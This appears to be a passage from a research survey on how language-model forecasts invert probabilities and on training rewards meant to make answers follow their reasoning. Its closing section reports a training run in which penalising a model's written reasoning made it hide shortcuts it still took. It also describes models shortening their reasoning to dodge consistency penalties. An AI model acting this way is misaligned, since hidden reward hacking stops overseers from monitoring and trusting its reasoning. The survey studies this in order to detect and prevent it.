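They did count unusable answers, such as missing or unreadable ones. When models researched each question from scratch, the failure rate was zero for Claude Opus 4.8, 4.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Without research tools, gpt-oss-120b had no failures in 3,188 forecasts, so the answer format alone doesn't explain its difficulties. These rates don't include inversions, because a swapped answer is still readable. An inverted answer also scores much worse than an unreadable one. The benchmark replaces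 an unreadable yes-or-no answer with 50/50, which scores 0.5 on its scale, while an inverted 90% forecast has an expected score of 1.46.

AlphaBet, the training method described in *ALPHABET*, uses Forecast-Dojo's questions and almost the same format. During training, it checks that the answer is valid JSON, that the probabilities are numbers, and that they sum to between 0.95 and 1.05. Each failed check deducts up to a third of a point. {"YES": 0.9, "NO": 0.9} fails the sum check, but an answer with the YES and NO probabilities swapped passes all three.

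One version of AlphaBet also keeps a notebook between forecasts of the same event. The notebook contains a probability assessment, and the format checks test whether it agrees with the answer. This could expose a swap that affects only one of them, but it would miss a wrong probability that the model wrote in both places.

### Restating the event

A sentence in the model's own words can show which event the model estimated, whereas a fixed label such as "YES" shows only what the number is supposed to mean. If the model writes "the probability that A does not win is 75%", a reader can see that the number is for the opposite event and correct it to 25%. If it writes "the probability that A wins is 75%", the reader can compare that complete claim with the reasoning. Software could also flag restatements that contain a "not" or name the wrong team.

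The restatement should come before the number, because a language model writes in order and earlier words can influence later ones. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) applies this point to the names of data fields. In constrained decoding, software blocks any next token that would break the required format, then divides each remaining token's probability by the sum of those probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that 0.1 and 0.9 are single tokens and that both fit the format. The division doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, so a model that was twice as likely to write the inverted number is still twice as likely to write it.

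The name of the field can change that ratio, because the model generates the name before the value. The paper's method changes only the wording of a field's name and keeps the order, number and type of fields the same. A researcher could study inversions the same way, by asking identical questions with fields named "probability", "prob_yes" and "probability_that_A_wins" and counting the inversions under each name. Until someone does, descriptive names and restatements are sensible but untested, though they add only a few words.

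### Asking about both outcomes together

A model could also estimate the probabilities of an event and its complement in one answer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tried this with Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025). They used 480 questions about dice so that they could compare each estimate with the exact probability.

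| Method | Average miss from a sum of one | Mean squared error | Correlation with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.73 |
| Separate requests, normalized | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.71 |
| One request, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Asking for both probabilities together made the answers consistent and significantly more accurate. Normalizing the separate answers made them almost as consistent but no more accurate, so a correct sum can't explain the gain in accuracy. However, the combined request showed the model both events and let it reason first, whereas the separate requests allowed only an intuitive number. Reasoning alone might explain the whole gain.

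The combined answers were still often wrong, with a mean squared error of 0.07, or a typical error of about 26 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues point out that giving a fair coin a 10% chance of heads and a 90% chance of tails is consistent but inaccurate. They didn't count how many of the errors were inversions.

A combined request also stops a negation check from working, because the model can get the second number by subtracting the first from one. If the first is inverted, the second will be too, and the two will still sum to one. Combined requests could therefore reduce the number of inversions while hiding the ones that remain. A reasonable compromise is to record the combined answer and, for a sample of questions, ask about the complement again in a separate request.

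### Building the probability from parts

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system that splits a forecast into steps that someone can check. The model first estimates a base probability of Yes, preferably with a formula. It then lists other factors and gives each one a multiplier for the odds (the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No). The multiplier is above 1 if the factor favors Yes and below 1 if it favors No. The final odds are the base odds times all the multipliers.

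One question was whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The price was $296.71, and the model calculated that reaching $300 would take a rise of 0.721 of a typical day's movement. The normal distribution gives a 76.4% chance of a smaller rise or a fall, so the base probability of Yes was 100% − 76.4% = 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The model gave multipliers of 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 for Apple's recent failures to stay above $300 and 1.12 for its strong earnings. Multiplying the base odds by all three gives 0.229, or a probability of 19%. The stock didn't close above $300.

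This record could expose inversions at several points. If the model had written a final forecast of 81%, recalculating from the odds would have exposed the error by giving 19%. If it had forgotten to subtract 76.4% from 100%, the final forecast would have been 71%. Recalculating only the last step wouldn't reveal that error, but checking the formula would. A reader can also catch a reversed multiplier by comparing it with the factor's written assessment. Reversing the 0.78 to 1.28 would raise the forecast only from 19% to 27%, which might not look suspicious.

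An OpenAI research agent gave 75% on the same question, close to the 76.4% that a missed subtraction would produce. But its report argued that Yes was "significantly more likely" than No, so this was a bad forecast and not an inversion.

AuditForecast improves accuracy. With GPT-5.4, it had a Brier score of 0.1225 on 562 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary search agent. It also scored better on questions from Kalshi, a second prediction market. Cao and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time on 37 events.

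| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0764 |
| Adding and subtracting percentage points instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| Combining the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No check that a factor is missing from the base probability | 0.0817 |
| No check that the factors are independent | 0.0824 |

The comparison with prose comes closest to testing the answer format, and the average scores differ by 0.0051. Inverting a single 72% forecast among the 37 events would worsen the average by about the same amount, so the score alone can't show whether explicit arithmetic prevented an inversion or just produced slightly better estimates.

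An LLM judge also compared the factors in stock forecasts with what happened afterwards and rated the direction of 73% of the factors correct. The other 27% aren't necessarily inversions, because good earnings can be a sound reason to favor Yes even if the stock then falls.

### When the number has no clear definition

No format helps if the model's number measures something other than what the reader thinks it does. *GlassBallAI* (louidev, 2026) describes a dataset of stock-price forecasts by Google's Gemini models, each with a direction and a "confidence". Among the 114 Gemini 2.5 Flash forecasts with confidence above 0.9, only about 28% had the right direction. If confidence meant the probability of being right, many of these forecasts would look like inversions, since reversing every direction would make most of them correct.

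But the confidence field measured the strength of the evidence. A company can get a lot of news coverage while its stock remains unpredictable, so high confidence and low accuracy don't contradict each other. The 28% is also uncertain, because another forum user recalculated it with public price data and got about 44%. With only 114 forecasts, 44% is consistent with guessing between up and down.

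The developer has since added a field called "probability_of_correctness" and explicitly instructed the model to use it to estimate the chance that its predicted direction is right. The old field remains for its original purpose. In September 2026 the developer set the rules for testing the new field on later forecasts. The new field still needs the usual conversion when the model predicts a fall.

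The reference value can be unclear too. Yuan and colleagues compare a model's confidence with a "gold confidence" based on forecasts from Metaculus users. For a yes-or-no question, they take the probability *P* that the users gave to the correct answer, calculate *x* = ln(*P*/0.5)/ln 2, and convert it to 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). If the users gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, the gold confidence is 70%. Even if they were certain of it, the gold confidence is only 73%. A model that agreed with the users and reported 90% would therefore seem overconfident.

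This comparison also leaves out whether the model answered Yes or No. When the gold confidence is 70%, a model that reports 70% gets a perfect confidence score with either answer. Yuan and colleagues measure accuracy separately, so a reversed answer would show up in the accuracy score but not in the confidence score.

### Order and wording

Forecast-Dojo and AuditForecast both ask for the reasoning before the final probability, so the model can use that reasoning when it gives the number. AuditForecast also places a text field just before each important number, such as the assessment before a factor's multiplier. Neither study tested the opposite order. For LLM judges, Zhang and colleagues found better agreement when the verdict came first, so putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the answer will match it.

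Questions should avoid negation where possible, since models often overlook it. Zhu and colleagues worded the complement of rolling a 5 as rolling "a number other than 5", with no "not". In *Beyond Calibration*, however, removing "not" made one set of answers less consistent. Asking only about the positive event and subtracting in software is safer. If a forecasting platform asks "Will A fail to win?", a developer can ask the model "Will A win?" and subtract the answer from 100%. The record should note the subtraction so that nobody repeats it. This practice is sensible but untested as a way to reduce inversions.

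The developer also has to choose between the number the model writes and the first-token readout, which for Qwen was much less consistent.

### Software that reads the answer

Software can invert a correct answer when reading it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* asked small models trivia questions, challenged their answers, and had an LLM judge label each response CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first program used to read these labels searched for CORRECT before INCORRECT. Because the word INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT.

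A pilot run produced 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED and none of the other two, with 100% accuracy on the models' initial answers. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read responses in which a model settled on a wrong answer. They changed the program to match whole words and to look for INCORRECT first. They had saved the responses, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

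This error was visible in the totals because it affected every negative verdict. A program that misread only one verdict in a hundred would produce believable totals, so a developer should also test the program on answers with known meanings.

Grading a response by searching it for the correct answer can fail in a similar way. One model in the study gave up the correct answer, Mars, and responded "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". A search for "Mars" would mark this response as correct. Using the LLM judge instead of this kind of search changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. It raised the measured rate at which the models gave up correct answers by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

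Forecast-Dojo's football example could cause the same error. The label for a draw, "Draw (Leeds United FC vs. Manchester City FC)", comes before the label for a Leeds win. A program that took the first label containing "Leeds United FC" would record 17% for Leeds instead of 50%. The benchmark's exact matching avoids this error, which a developer can confirm by running the program on the example.

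## Which training signals make the answer follow the reasoning?

Answers match the reasoning more often when training rewards the match, at least on multiple-choice questions. On one set of legal questions, such a reward cut the mismatch rate from 31% to 6%. No published experiment seems to have tried this with probabilities. One risk is that a model learns to write reasoning that fits its answers without changing how it chooses them.

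### What an outcome-only reward leaves out

An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer. If a model argues for option B but answers C, and C is correct, training reinforces the whole response, including the contradiction.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026) tested whether models come to rely on their reasoning as training with outcome rewards improves their answers. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems and matrix puzzles, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

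One property is causal importance, which the researchers measured by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. They compared *p*ₖ, the probability of its eventual answer after *k* tokens, with *p*_T, the probability after all *T* tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The score is the average of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T) over every cut. It is zero if the model is as sure of its answer before it writes anything as it is at the end.

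The other property is sufficiency. To measure it, the researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The score was 1 if GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had more or less chosen its answer before it started to write. Where both scores ended low, a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average than the version that reasoned. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned did 18 points better.

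So an outcome-only reward lets the reasoning become disconnected from the answer on tasks that the model can do without reasoning. This differs from teaching the model to reverse its answers, and neither sufficiency nor causal importance would detect a reversal. If the reasoning clearly supports B but the model records C, GPT-4o-mini will still choose B with or without the question, so sufficiency is 1. If the model switched to C only at the last step, causal importance is also high.

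Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both scores. The first, tested on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, was to train the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the answers left out, before applying the usual reward. With only 64 examples per run, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second method needs no examples and adds either sufficiency or causal importance to the outcome reward. Adding either one generally raised both scores and left accuracy about the same.

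A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its reasoning, since GPT-4o-mini would then be given the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured sufficiency after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

### Mismatches on exam questions

In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with an outcome-only reward on Chinese legal exam questions, some of which have several correct options. Its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5%. In a pilot run of the same kind of training, the share of responses whose reasoning didn't match the answer also rose, from 7% to 31%.

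They sort the mismatches into three kinds.

| Kind | Example of the reasoning | Example of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-selection | supports A and C | A |
| Over-exclusion | rules out every option | B |
| Dissociated answer | supports A | D |

Over-selection and dissociated answers caused most of the rise. Only dissociated answers are referent inversions, because over-selection drops part of the conclusion and over-exclusion leaves no conclusion to reverse. The 31% is therefore an upper limit on inversions, and the true figure is probably much lower.

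Their training method, CLARITY, has two stages. For the first 500 questions, the model earns a reward for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. This makes the reasoning easy to check. The second stage drops that requirement and adds a reader, a 7B model with no special training. The reader sees the question and the reasoning but not the recorded answer, and names the options that the reasoning supports. The model scores 1 for a right answer and loses 1 if the recorded answer doesn't match the reader's or the reasoning is too unclear to read. A right answer that contradicts its reasoning therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong answer that follows from its reasoning. As training goes on, the researchers also recombine the options of easy questions into harder questions.

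The best-known figures from the paper are that reasoning was consistent with 76.9% of correct answers after standard training and 96.5% after CLARITY. They come from these counts:

| Training | Right, consistent | Right, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 951 | 285 | 513 | 365 |
| CLARITY | 1,150 | 42 | 840 | 82 |

Each row adds up to 2,114 and matches the paper's results for the 7B model on the legal validation questions, so the two percentages don't cover medicine, the other field in the study. They also exclude wrong answers, where consistency rose from 58.4% to 91.1%. The two models answered different sets of questions correctly, one with 1,236 questions and the other with 1,192. DeepSeek-V3 judged consistency, and its judgments correlated only moderately (0.61) with a person's on samples of 100 responses from each field.

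Lin and colleagues also report a gain of 7.5% in "final accuracy", the share of answers that are both right and consistent. Averaged over law and medicine, this share rose from 51.4% to 58.9%. Plain accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%, and on the legal questions it fell by two points. Without the recombined questions, CLARITY was just as consistent, but average accuracy fell to 59.3%. The consistency reward seems to have made the reasoning and the answers match without making the answers more accurate.

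Treating consistency as a sign of quality can therefore be misleading. Of the consistent answers, 35% were wrong after outcome-only training and 42% were wrong after CLARITY. The share rose because many wrong answers that used to contradict their reasoning now came with reasoning that supported them.

### Asking again with the options shuffled

ACRE does without a second reader. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, designed it for models that answer questions about images and videos. It works as follows:

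1. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an option.
2. Software shuffles the options, so the one labeled B might now be D.
3. The model receives the shuffled question together with its original reasoning, and chooses again without writing anything new.
4. Software compares the two choices with each other and with the right answer, and adds a bonus to the usual reward.

The bonus is 1 if both choices are right, 0.9 if exactly one is, 0.3 if the model makes the same wrong choice twice, and 0 if it makes two different wrong choices.

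If a right first answer earns 1 from the usual reward, ACRE gives a total of 0.9 to a model that reasons well, records the wrong answer by mistake and then chooses correctly after the shuffle. It gives 0.3 to a model that reasons badly and makes the same wrong choice twice. An outcome-only reward would give both models nothing, so ACRE distinguishes a recording mistake from bad reasoning. It is much more lenient when a right first answer is followed by a wrong one, which still earns 1.9 out of 2.

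ACRE improved consistency only slightly by the most direct measure. On MMVU, a set of expert-level video questions, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.3% of answers consistent with the reasoning before reinforcement learning, 79.7% after standard reinforcement learning and 82.8% after ACRE. Human experts who read 50 responses judged 86%, 82% and 86% consistent, so ACRE and standard reinforcement learning differed by two responses. In the shuffle test, the model made the same choice both times on 74.6% of questions instead of 49.8%, a much larger change, but ACRE trains for this directly. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.7% on video questions and from 58.3% to 59.8% on mathematics. The extra step added about a quarter to the training time.

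A model can fail the shuffle test without inverting its answer. If its reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", a model that follows it exactly will choose whatever is labeled C after the shuffle. Huang and colleagues attribute some very low scores before reinforcement learning to this habit of naming options by letter. Part of what models learn from ACRE may simply be to name an option by its content, which is a good precaution against referent inversions.

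### A separate score for consistency

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied four Qwen models that process images and text. They collected about 719,000 responses during outcome-only training and had GPT-5 check whether the answer in each response matched the conclusion of its reasoning. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common.

Cao and colleagues found that when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in another model, Video-R1-7B. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had sound reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had the reverse. Definitions may explain some of the difference, because Cao and colleagues count reasoning with no clear conclusion as a mismatch, and a missing conclusion can't be right. When the two disagree, a developer can't assume that the reasoning is correct.

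CORA trains a small classifier on part of a set of about 90,000 responses labeled by GPT-5. Given a question, the reasoning and an answer, the classifier returns the probability that the reasoning supports the answer, which CORA uses as the consistency reward. On the responses held back for testing, the classifier was right 87% of the time overall and 81% on mathematics.

The harder problem is combining that number with the reward for a right answer. Standard GRPO adds the rewards together before dividing by the group's standard deviation (SD). If four responses are all correct, only their consistency scores differ. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 would give the last response an adjustment of −1.73, exactly what a single wrong answer among four would get. CORA instead standardizes each reward separately and weights the results:

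adjustment = *α* × (task reward − average) / SD + *β* × (consistency reward − average) / SD

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *α* was 1 and *β* was 0.5 or 0.05, depending on the task. With *β* at 0.5, the adjustment in the example shrinks to −0.87.

Training with a consistency reward produced fewer mismatches than outcome-only training in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher accuracy in 15. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the clearest gains. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, its mismatches fell from 16.3% to 3.4% while accuracy rose by half a point. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still had mismatches in nearly every puzzle answer. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write too little for the reward to work on.

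Simply adding the two rewards reduced mismatches to about 1% or less on three of the five benchmarks. But accuracy was lower than with CORA on all five, and on three of them it was lower than with no consistency reward.

### Judges that need good reasons

Developers usually train a generative reward model on whether its verdicts are correct. Three recent methods also evaluate its rationales, though they mainly target correct verdicts with bad reasons, not reversed verdicts.

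*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes a judge that compares replies to someone whose presentation went badly. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. The verdict follows from the rationale, so there is no inversion. An outcome-only reward gives this judge 1. R-Align gives 1 only if the verdict is right and the rationale passes review, and 0 otherwise. For the review, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference rationale in advance, and GPT-OSS-120B picks out the decisive reasons in it and checks whether the judge found them.

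On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had rationales that failed this review. Outcome-only training raised the share to 46.9%, and R-Align lowered it to 29.2%.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a judge model partial credit for its rationale. They break human explanations into separate reasons and match them one to one with the judge's list of reasons. The rationale score is the average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. For example, if people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the judge's first and second reasons had matched instead, the score would be 0.5. The reward equals this score if the verdict is right and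 0 if it is wrong.

In another experiment, rewarding only the rationale led the judge to start giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, because the reward didn't depend on getting the verdict right. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a training signal producing something like inversions.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) presents DeCERT, a method that scores rationales without reference explanations. It scores each rationale from 0 to 1 on soundness (whether the evidence supports its claims), coverage (whether it addresses the important differences between the responses) and decision support (whether the verdict follows). The overall quality, *Q*, is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes *Q* zero.

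Decision support comes close to a test for inversions. For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that response A is better on correctness and following instructions, and doesn't mention completeness or clarity. In the worst case for A, response B wins on both unmentioned criteria, and A still leads by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Decision support for the verdict "A" is then (1 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. If the judge writes the same rationale but prints "B", the worst case is that A wins on all four criteria, which gives B a margin of −1 and decision support of 0.

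DeCERT then ranks several judgments of the same pair by (*O* + *λQ*)/(1 + *λ*), where *O* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and *λ* is between 0 and 1. The highest- and lowest-ranked judgments become a training pair for DPO. When every verdict in the group is right, *Q* alone determines the pair, provided the gap is large enough. A right verdict always outranks a wrong one, so a verdict that contradicts its rationale but happens to be right can still rank first.

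The table compares each method with outcome-only training of the same base model.

| Method | Base model | Judge's accuracy | Models trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align (Lai and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 75.5% → 76.3% on HelpSteer3 | average of eight benchmarks: 59.4 → 61.7 |
| Rationale × verdict (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.7% → 82.0% on JudgeBench | creative writing: 62.0 → 69.1 |
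| DeCERT (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 48.3% → 52.0% on JudgeBench, counting only pairs judged right in both orders | no result in the main experiments |

The most practical argument for checking a judge's rationales is the effect on the models trained with that judge. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, training with an 8B judge produced a score of 57.6 when the judge had outcome-only training, 58.1 when it had no extra training, and 59.7 when it was trained with R-Align. Across the judges they compared, the trained models' performance had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were both right and well reasoned, but at most 0.38 with plain accuracy. These correlations rest on only a handful of judges, several of them closely related. The gains were also uneven, since the model trained with the 8B R-Align judge did worse at following instructions. The improvement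 that Wang and colleagues found on difficult prompts, from 19.1 to 21.2, is within the margin of error.

We can't tell how much of any gain came from fewer inverted verdicts. Suppose B is the better response and a judge explains this well but prints "A". R-Align and the product reward both give it 0, the same as a judge whose explanation was also wrong. They improve on an outcome-only reward when the rationale argues for the worse response but the verdict names the better one. The outcome-only reward gives full credit in that case, while R-Align should give none.

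### What transfers to probabilities

The Brier score is already a good outcome reward for forecasting models. It is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, so it penalizes inversions on average. But suppose two responses both state 90% and the event doesn't happen. The first response's reasoning supported 90%, while the second's supported 10% but its final answer was inverted. Both receive −0.81, although the second response's reasoning was very nearly right.

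The reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* deducts points for gibberish and for a missing explanation, and can add points for a good one. It does not compare the explanation with the stated probability.

One could add such a comparison. The following is a proposal, which none of these studies tests. A reader sees the question and the reasoning without the final number, and reports the range of probabilities that the reasoning supports. If *d* is the distance from the recorded probability *r* to the nearest end of that range, and *y* is the outcome, the reward is

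−(*r* − *y*)² − *λd*

In the football match, the reasoning might support a 20–30% chance that A wins. A recorded 25% gets no penalty. A polarity inversion, recorded as 75%, is penalized for being 45 percentage points above the range, and a referent inversion, recorded as 50%, for being 20 points above it.

The weight *λ* has to be large enough that a lucky inversion doesn't raise the total score. Inverting a forecast of *p* changes the stated probability by |2*p* − 1| and improves the Brier score by the same amount when the unlikely outcome happens. If the reader recovers *p* exactly, a weight of 1 cancels this gain. For example, a sound 90% and an inverted 10% would both score −0.81 if the event doesn't happen. If it does, the sound forecast would score −0.01 and the inverted one −1.61. Referent inversions can need a larger weight. Recording 50% instead of 25% improves the score by 0.3125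 if A wins but changes the probability by only 0.25, so the weight would have to be 1.25. A weight of 2 is enough for any pair of numbers.

But a heavy weight also gives the reader a lot of power. With *λ* at 2, the model always does best in expectation by recording a number inside the reader's range, even if it believes something else and the reader has misunderstood the text. At 1, it still does best to move its number by up to 50 points to reach the range. Readers raise too many false alarms to have this much influence over every forecast. It would be safer to apply the penalty only when the gap is very large, because most small misreadings would then have no effect.

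Vague reasoning is another difficulty. If the model isn't penalized when the reader answers "can't tell", it can avoid penalties by being vague. Penalizing that answer, however, takes points away from honest reasoning that happens not to contain a figure. CLARITY penalized unclear reasoning, but only after a stage that taught the model to be clear. A forecasting version could similarly begin by rewarding a sentence that names the event and gives its probability.

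ACRE suggests a version without a reader. The model would be given its own reasoning again and asked for the probability that A does *not* win, and the reward would depend on whether this and its original probability sum to one. Unlike an ordinary negation check, this keeps the analysis fixed, so a failure must come from the last step. It would still miss the errors that an ordinary negation check misses, so the reward would also need the Brier score.

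### When a penalty changes only the text

The main objection to these training signals is that rewarding a model based on its written reasoning may teach it to change what it writes without changing how it reaches its answer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

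The model could avoid Google's penalty just by leaving something out. It can avoid a penalty for mismatches by correcting the number, by rewriting the reasoning to suit the number, or by writing something the reader can't interpret. If the reasoning was sound and the model slipped at the end, correcting the number also improves its Brier score, so both rewards favor the correction. If the model had settled on the number before it began to reason, rewriting the reasoning may well be easier, and the resulting forecast would pass every audit without being any better founded than before.

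The consistency experiments give some evidence of this. When Lin and colleagues skipped the first stage of CLARITY, the model's responses became much shorter and more superficial, and the researchers suspect that it was hiding complicated reasoning to avoid penalties. Using a weak reader for the reward also led to simpler text that the reader could easily parse. That reader, a 1.5B model, caught only 40% of the mismatches that DeepSeek-V3 found, compared with 94% for the 7B reader.

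However, leaving the reasoning out of the reward can make it worse. Wang and colleagues found that under an outcome-only reward, the share of the judge's stated reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included the rationale, this one-sided praise almost vanished. Sun and colleagues tested whether training had improved more than the wording of rationales by changing an important fact in one response. Their Llama judge's rationales took account of the change 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that a rationale may still not reflect how the judge decides.

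A developer worried about this has gentler options, though they are largely untested for inversions. The simplest is to have software remove mismatched responses before GRPO calculates the group's average. An inverted answer that happens to score well is then no longer reinforced, and the remaining responses get no extra reward for having passed. This filtering doesn't teach the model to stop inverting, and it wastes some data. It also has to be done before the average is calculated, because training directly on the responses that pass would favor whatever style the reader finds easiest.

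Another option is to apply the mismatch penalty only to the tokens of the final number and train the reasoning on the ordinary reward alone. This targets the step where the error occurred. But the same network generates both parts, so the penalty could still change the reasoning somewhat.

ACRE rewards agreement without penalizing any particular content, so a model has no direct reason to hide a thought that leads to a stable answer. The causal-importance reward needs no reader, and it addresses the concern that reasoning has no effect on the answer by rewarding the model only if the reasoning changes its likely answer. It can't detect an inversion on its own. A reader that supplies the reward shouldn't also be used to measure success, because the model has learned to produce outputs that this reader scores highly.
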